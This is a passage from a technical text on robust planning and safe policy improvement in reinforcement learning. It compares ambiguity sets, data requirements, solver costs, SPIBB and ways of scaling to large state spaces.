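If the posterior is roughly normal, the quantile has a closed form, the mean of pᵀz minus a multiple of its standard deviation. This makes it possible to compare how much data each approach needs. The table gives the transitions per pair at which the worst case costs at most 5 per cent of the range of z, which is the most that an unweighted budget of 0.1 can cost, again with five actions and δ = 0.05:

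| Approach | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball, concentration bound | 15,700 | 141,000 |
| L1 ball, equally likely successors, average error only | 6,300 | 64,000 |
| L1 ball, order of values known in advance | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| Quantile for one z, normal posterior | 1,100 | 1,500 |

The amount of data needed grows linearly with the number of states for an L1 ball that protects all value functions, but only logarithmically for approaches that protect one value function or one known order.

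Lobo and colleagues measured the return at the fifth percentile of held-out posterior models, which tests the policy itself and not the bound that comes with it:

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile from samples | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Quantile, normal posterior | 67.3 | 453 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible L1 ball, optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
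| Credible L1 ball, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| L1 ball, concentration bound | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The quantile method clearly performs best on the population problems. On the inventory problem, the weighted ball nearly matches it, and a "soft-robust" method does slightly better than both, at 461. On RiverSwim, the differences among the top four methods are within the margin of error.

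A sweep of the sampled version takes on the order of S²AM operations, M times as many as an ordinary sweep. With 1,000 states, α is 1 in 20,000, so M must be at least about 20,000, and storing the samples for five actions would take 800 gigabytes in double precision. With a Dirichlet posterior, the normal version needs only the mean and variance of z under p̄, so its update takes little more computation than an ordinary one and needs none of the L1 solvers. But it relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where a rare and very bad successor can make the approximation poor.

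### Successors missing from the log

In their 2021 timing experiments, Ho and colleagues allowed nature to put probability only on successors with positive nominal probability. When p̄ comes from observed frequencies, these are the successors that appear in the log. Petrik and Russell applied the same restriction to their concentration sets. Russel and colleagues built it into their priors, which were flat over the successors known from the data to be reachable.

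The restriction makes updates sparse. With equal weights this saves little time, because the only unobserved successor that the sorting algorithm needs is the worst state in the model. With unequal weights, many unobserved states could be receivers, so the saving can be large. The sets also become less pessimistic, because nature can no longer jump to the worst state. If only 20 successors are possible, 2^20 replaces 2^S in the concentration bound, and a budget of 0.1 in the 1,000-state model needs about 5,100 transitions per pair instead of 141,000.

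With this restriction, the proof of the bound holds only if the list of possible successors is fixed before anyone looks at the data. The list can come from physical knowledge, for example that a cart cannot jump across its track, but not from the log, which may have missed real transitions. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and breaks down for good with probability 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.995 its value is 67. There is a 37 per cent chance that 100 logged transitions contain no breakdown. If they contain none, a set restricted to the logged successors rules out breakdowns whatever the budget, and the computed worst case is 200, three times the true value. An unrestricted ball with a budget of 0.1 allows a breakdown probability of 0.05 and gives 18, a very cautious but valid lower bound.

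Over a whole model, the omissions can be larger. With 100 transitions for each of 5,000 pairs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that no pair is missing a successor with a probability of about 11 per cent or more. The restriction fails worst for actions that the baseline policy rarely took. If the log contains an action only once in some state, the restricted set contains only the distribution that gives the observed successor probability 1. The robust planner then ignores all uncertainty about that action, even though there is almost no data on it.

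## How far solver cost limits safe policy improvement on large state spaces

A log of past transitions supplies a nominal model and a budget for each state-action pair. To decide whether to replace the baseline policy, a planner still has to solve the robust model and compare the result with the baseline. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe the standard way to do this. With the estimation steps included, it runs as follows:

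```
1. estimate the nominal distributions p̄ from the log
2. compute budgets that hold for all state-action pairs at once with confidence 1 − δ
3. solve the robust model; call the policy π and its worst-case return R
4. compute the baseline's best-case return B over the same ambiguity set
5. if R > B, switch to π;   otherwise keep the baseline
```

The baseline's true return is unknown, so step 4 computes an upper bound on it by running a robust evaluation with −z in place of z.

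The test is hard to pass. Suppose that in every state, each action leads to an outcome worth either 1 or 0, and the baseline's action has a nominal probability of 0.5 of the good outcome. At γ = 0.995 the baseline is worth 100. A budget of 0.1 allows 0.05 of probability to shift either way, so the baseline's best case is 110. A new policy passes only if its worst case exceeds 110, which requires a nominal probability of the good outcome above 0.6, a nominal improvement of 20 per cent. If the log also records the baseline's returns, their average can replace the best case. If the baseline's return were known to be 100, a nominal probability just above 0.55 would be enough.

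One pass through the procedure requires one robust solve and one evaluation of the baseline policy. Using the optimised weights of Behzadian and colleagues adds an ordinary solve of the nominal model, plus another robust solve each time the weights are recomputed from the latest values. RSVF, which fits the ambiguity sets to the value function, requires a robust solve in every round.

A planner may also want to know how wrong the model could be before the switch stops being safe. As the budgets grow, R falls and B rises, so we can scale all the budgets by a common factor and bisect to find the largest factor that still passes the test. Ten halvings narrow the starting interval about a thousandfold, and each requires a robust solve and a baseline evaluation. The planner must fix the required confidence beforehand, since shrinking the budgets until the test passes would defeat its purpose.

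### The arithmetic for 10,000 states

The table compares two versions of a model with 10,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.995 and a separate budget for each of its 100,000 state-action pairs. The dense version allows every state as a successor, and the sparse version allows 20 possible successors per pair. In both, value iteration takes about 1,380 sweeps to cut its error a thousandfold.

| | Every state possible | 20 successors per pair |
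|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | 1 billion | 2 million |
| Storage | 8 GB | 24 MB, including indices |
| Multiplications in 1,380 ordinary sweeps | 1.4 trillion | 2.8 billion |
| Time with homotopy, unequal weights | about 34 minutes | under a minute |
| Time with Gurobi, unequal weights | about 21 hours | about half an hour |
| Logged transitions for budgets of 0.1 | 139 billion | 570 million |

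The times are rough extrapolations from measurements that Ho and colleagues made in 2021 on a 12-core desktop. The dense-model times are based on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of transition probabilities, which is up to 375 million in the 1,000-state inventory model. The sparse-model times are based on the assumption that a minimisation takes about as long as in the cart-pole problem. With equal weights, a robust sweep can take little longer than an ordinary one. An ordinary sweep of the dense model has to read all 8 GB, which takes 0.2 seconds at 40 GB per second, or about five minutes for all the sweeps.

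In the dense model, a special-purpose solver cuts the solve time from most of a day to half an hour or less. In the sparse model, even Gurobi is tolerably fast for a single solve. Shorter solve times do not reduce the 139 billion logged transitions in the last row, which the concentration bound requires at 95 per cent confidence. At 12 bytes each, these transitions would take up 1.7 terabytes, about 200 times as much as the model they are meant to estimate.

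A nominal model built from the observed frequencies in a small log is sparse, because it has at most one positive entry per logged transition. Ten million transitions therefore give at most ten million positive probabilities, which fit in 120 MB with their indices. Memory is mostly a problem for dense models, which come from formulas, such as the demand distribution in the inventory problem, or from a prior that gives every successor some probability.

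Fast updates remove most of the difference in running time between a robust sweep and an ordinary one. In 2026, Ho and colleagues reduced the remaining difference for shared budgets. Their method finds the same smallest budgets as bisection, and on unweighted test models with up to 100 states it was up to 30 times faster than the 2018 homotopy method.

Faster updates don't reduce the size of the model or the number of sweeps. Partial policy iteration needs fewer full sweeps, but with 10,000 states, evaluating a policy exactly means solving 10,000 linear equations with a matrix of up to 0.8 GB. All these methods also visit every state. If a state consists of ten variables with ten levels each, there are 10 billion states. The value function alone then takes 80 GB, and even an ordinary, non-robust sweep is impractical.

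### Small experiments in which the safety test was the obstacle

Petrik and colleagues use a small example to show why the standard procedure is cautious. The baseline policy acts suboptimally in a state whose transitions are known exactly and optimally in a state whose transitions are very uncertain. Depending on the true model, the optimal policy earns between −9 and 11 and the baseline between −10 and 10. The optimal policy is better by exactly 1 in every model, because both policies face the same uncertain state. But the standard procedure keeps the baseline, because it compares the optimal policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10.

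A better criterion is the worst-case difference between the new policy's return and the baseline's under the same model. Maximising this difference is NP-hard, even with separate budgets, so Petrik and colleagues propose a heuristic. It sets the budget to zero for every action the baseline takes, then solves an ordinary robust model. This needs only one robust solve, so the special-purpose algorithms apply directly. The justification is that the baseline usually generated the log, so data on its actions are plentiful, and that errors in the estimates for those actions often affect both policies alike. Neither argument guarantees that the resulting policy is safe.

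The heuristic was tested on two problems. The first was a model of customers on a website, with 36 states and four actions. A random policy generated the data, and the baseline policy ignored one of the two state variables. With few samples, the heuristic improved on the baseline by much more than the standard robust procedure did, while the optimal policy of the nominal model could be much worse than the baseline. Computing time didn't matter because the problem had only 144 state-action pairs.

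The second problem was trading energy with a battery. The state is the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the energy price. The model has about 1,000 state-action pairs, but the physics of the battery is known, so only the transitions between ten price levels are uncertain. Each observed price change counts for all charge levels and actions, which greatly reduces the data needed. By the concentration bound, a budget of 0.1 for each price level requires about 2,400 observed price changes from that level. Here too the heuristic gave the best results in most cases.

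The battery problem also has a discount factor of 0.9999, so value iteration needs about 69,000 sweeps to reduce the error a thousandfold. A horizon this long can make even a small model slow to solve, and partial policy iteration can help most in such cases.

### Robust planning against baseline bootstrapping

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) contains the most extensive comparison. The method it proposes, SPIBB, needs no worst-case calculation. SPIBB treats a state-action pair as uncertain if the log contains fewer transitions for it than a threshold N. In each state, the new policy copies the baseline's probabilities for uncertain pairs and gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest value under the nominal model.

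Suppose four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the baseline policy plays them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and fourth actions are uncertain. SPIBB keeps their probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.7 to the third action. A looser variant may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it, so it drops the first action and plays the third with probability 0.8 and the fourth with probability 0.2. Either rule adds almost nothing to the running time of ordinary policy iteration.

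The main test was a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the optimal return was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, repeated the experiment 100,000 times, and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent. They also used randomly generated models, which had 50 states according to the main text but 25 according to the appendix.

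The robust method did badly, and its safety test failed in every benchmark run, so the full procedure would always have kept the baseline. On the grid, the test failed for all logs of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Each trajectory has at least eight steps, so 50,000 trajectories contain on average at least 4,000 transitions per state-action pair.

Laroche and colleagues therefore also reported the robust policy without the test, which performed worse than the optimal policy of the nominal model. The robust policy kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never moved it toward the goal. This may be because their ambiguity set covers rewards as well as transitions, so a rarely tried action could carry a penalty in the worst case. SPIBB performed at least as well as the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent of runs, except with very low thresholds on the smallest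 logs.

Computing time did not limit the experiments on finite models, which used 100 processors for 24 hours, or less than 90 seconds of processor time per repetition for all the algorithms and log sizes together. Laroche and colleagues left out the heuristic of Petrik and colleagues partly because of its "high complexity". That reason is weak, since the heuristic solves the same kind of robust model as the method they included. Their other objections are stronger. Their baselines try every action in every state, so the heuristic would set every budget to zero and return the nominal policy. The heuristic's safety test also failed consistently.

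The comparison is less fair to robust planning than it looks, because the experiments did not let every method depart equally far from its theory. Laroche and colleagues tried ten confidence parameters for the robust method, from δ = 0.05 to δ = 1, and found that the choice hardly mattered. All ten gave nearly the same very large budget, because with 25 states the number of subsets dominates the budget formula, and raising δ from 0.05 to 1 lowers the budget by only 6 per cent.

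The other methods were tuned much more freely. One of them solves an ordinary model after subtracting from each reward a penalty that shrinks with the number of observations n. In the grid, the theoretical penalty is about 100/√n, but the setting that worked was 0.003/√n, more than 30,000 times smaller. The SPIBB experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the SPIBB formula requires a threshold of about 8 million. At a threshold of 10, the proven bound on the loss is about 180 in a problem where no return exceeds 1.

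SPIBB's safety in these experiments is therefore an empirical result, and a robust planner with an equally well-tuned budget might have done much better. Later papers keep to similar thresholds. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 as the best compromise. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) notes that a binary search gives the threshold for a required loss and confidence, which takes no extra solves. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the full guarantee requires a "substantial" amount of data for each state-action pair, and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative.

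Solver speed begins to matter when the planner tunes the budget. Suppose a planner gives up the formal guarantee and chooses among ten budgets by testing each on 100 simulated logs, which takes 1,000 robust solves. For the dense model with 10,000 states, the estimates above come to more than two years with Gurobi and 24 days with value iteration and homotopy. If partial policy iteration kept its 57-fold advantage on the inventory problem with 1,000 states, it would take ten hours. With a slow solver, the planner therefore has to rely on the budget from the concentration bound, which failed in the grid.

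### Planning only where the system goes

Monte Carlo tree search avoids the table by planning only from the current state. It simulates possible futures, keeps statistics for the states it visits, and concentrates later simulations on the actions that look best. After each real step, it plans again from the new state. Castellini and co-authors combined it with SPIBB in 2023, which works because SPIBB's rule for a state depends only on the action counts and the baseline's probabilities in that state. As the number of simulations grows, the policy converges to the one SPIBB would compute from the whole table, and the method can handle much larger problems than SPIBB.

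SPIBB's bound applies to the fully optimised policy, so it does not directly cover a search that stops after a limited number of simulations. The search must also look far ahead when the discount factor is high. At γ = 0.995, rewards more than 900 steps away still account for about 1 per cent of the total weight, so a practical search has to cut the simulations short and estimate the remaining rewards.

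A robust version of the search would be harder. Simulations from the nominal model rarely visit unlikely successors, but the worst case in an L1 set depends on the successor with the lowest value, however unlikely it is. The search would need a lower bound on that value from another source.

### Merging states

State aggregation replaces the table with a smaller one by giving all the states in a cluster the same value. To keep the result safe, we can use the lowest updated value in the cluster. If L is the robust Bellman update, the new update for a cluster C is

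```
v(C) ← min over s in C   (Lv)(s)
```

This operator is still a contraction, and its fixed point v satisfies v(s) ≤ (Lv)(s) in every state. The robust update L is monotone, so applying it repeatedly to v gives a rising sequence that converges to the optimal robust values v*, which means v is a lower bound on v*. The same argument with the robust policy update shows that the greedy policy for v earns at least v in the worst case. This guarantee holds for any choice of clusters.

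Clusters that group states with very different values of v* make the bound loose. If v* varies by at most ε within each cluster, v is at most ε/(1 − γ) below v*, the same limit as for updates with an error of ε.

Aggregation reduces the need for data as well as memory. Suppose we merge the 10,000 states into 100 clusters before looking at the log. If the weights are equal and rewards do not depend on the successor, only the probability of reaching each cluster matters, so the dense model shrinks from 8 GB to 80 MB. In the concentration bound, 2^100 replaces 2^10,000, so a budget of 0.1 takes about 17,000 transitions per state-action pair instead of 1.4 million. Each sweep must still visit all 100,000 pairs to find the worst state in each cluster.

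RAAM, Petrik and Subramanian's aggregation method, limits nature's choice within each cluster by an L1 budget. With a budget of 2, nature can pick the worst state, so the computed value is a lower bound if the transition model is correct. A smaller budget usually gives a more accurate estimate, but that estimate may not be a lower bound.

### Fitting a function

Clusters don't help if there are too many states to visit even once. In 2014, Tamar, Mannor and Xu approximated the values of a robust model by a linear function of features of the state. A planner with 50 features stores 50 coefficients, whatever the number of states. In each round, the planner computes the robust update at a sample of states and fits new coefficients to the results by least squares.

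The inner minimisation has to change too, because we cannot enumerate all the states to find the one with the lowest value. The planner must either know the worst state or restrict nature to a short list of successors fixed in advance. With 20 successors, sorting takes almost no time, so solver speed is no longer a concern.

Convergence is a greater difficulty. The robust update shrinks the largest error over all states, while least squares controls an average squared error, and the two together can diverge. For a fixed policy, they converge if the sample reflects how often the nominal model visits each state in the long run, and if for some β < 1 every distribution p in the ambiguity set satisfies

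```
γ pᵢ  ≤  β p̄ᵢ        for every successor i
```

The update then shrinks the average error by a factor of β. At γ = 0.995, the condition requires that no probability rise by more than about 0.5 per cent of its nominal value. If a pair has 20 equally likely successors, its L1 budget must be below about 0.0005, which is far too small to cover the estimation error in any realistic log. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may converge with larger budgets, but there is no proof that it will.

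Even when the fitting method converges, the fitted values can lie above or below the true worst-case values. If v(s) is at most the robust policy update of v in every state, then v is still a lower bound on that policy's worst-case value, as in the argument for clusters. But proving this bound requires checking every state, not just a sample.

### The dual with one variable

A different form of the update makes it possible to learn from logged transitions without a table of probabilities. Researchers in this area usually state the L1 limit in terms of total variation, which is half the L1 distance and equals the amount of probability that nature can move. For equal weights and one state-action pair, the worst case is

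```
max over η   [  Σᵢ p̄ᵢ min(zᵢ, η)   −   (κ/2) (η − z_min)  ]
```

Here z_min is the lowest entry of z, and η ranges from z_min to the highest entry. The first term caps every value at η. The second subtracts the value lost by moving a probability of κ/2 from η to z_min. When η increases slightly, the first term grows in proportion to the nominal probability above η and the second in proportion to κ/2. The best η therefore has exactly κ/2 of the nominal probability above it, and it is the threshold at which the sorting algorithm stops.

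In the four-state example with z = (4, 3, 2, 1), p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and κ = 0.7, the best η is 3. The first term is then 2.4 and the second is 0.35 × 2 = 0.7. Their difference is 1.7, the same value as sorting gives.

The nominal probabilities now appear only in an average of min(z, η), which logged next states can estimate. Panaganti and co-authors used this in 2022 for fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns a function f(s,a) for the value of each action by repeated regression. Each state-action pair needs its own η, so a second function g(s,a) supplies it. With z_min known, for instance because there is a failure state worth zero, one round is:

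```
1. for each logged transition j:   zⱼ ← rⱼ + γ maxₐ f(next stateⱼ, a)
2. fit g to maximise the average of   min(zⱼ, gⱼ) − (κ/2)(gⱼ − z_min)
3. fit a new f to the targets         min(zⱼ, gⱼ) − (κ/2)(gⱼ − z_min)
```

Here gⱼ is the value of g at the state and action of transition j. If g is flexible enough, a single maximisation over g replaces the separate maximisations for each state-action pair. The time per round depends on the size of the log and the regression method, but not on the number of states.

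The worst case is a maximum over η, so any other η gives a lower value. Part of the guarantee therefore still holds, because a poorly fitted g makes the target too cautious on average. This is true only if g is fitted on separate data from those used to estimate the average, since g can otherwise fit chance patterns in the log. Errors in f can go in either direction, and the final value is not a certified lower bound on the policy's return.

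Here the budget protects against later changes in the system rather than against having too little data, because the logged next states come from the true distribution and the ambiguity set is centred on it. Safe policy improvement therefore needs a separate bound on the regression error, and such bounds usually assume that the log covers the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

Laroche and colleagues also used a neural network instead of a table, in a simulated helicopter task with continuous positions and speeds. Exact states almost never recur there, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many logged states lie nearby. With 10,000 logged transitions, ordinary deep Q-learning performed much worse than the baseline, while SPIBB improved on the baseline's average return and, with thresholds of 8 or more, also on its average over the worst 10 per cent of runs. One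 run took about an hour, including 20 minutes to compute the counts and 25 to train the network. The counting time grows with the square of the number of logged transitions, so ten times as many would need 33 hours for this step alone. The paper's safety theorem covers only finite models with true counts.

A planner can also test a fitted policy on data held back from training. Importance sampling reweights the logged trajectories by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions, and a statistical lower bound on the reweighted average return can serve as the guarantee. This method needs neither a model nor a list of states. But the weights multiply over the steps of a trajectory, and the data required grows exponentially with the trajectory's length, according to a 2017 result by Guo and others that Laroche and colleagues cite. On the 25-state grid, this approach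 worked best with its nominal confidence set to only 10 per cent.
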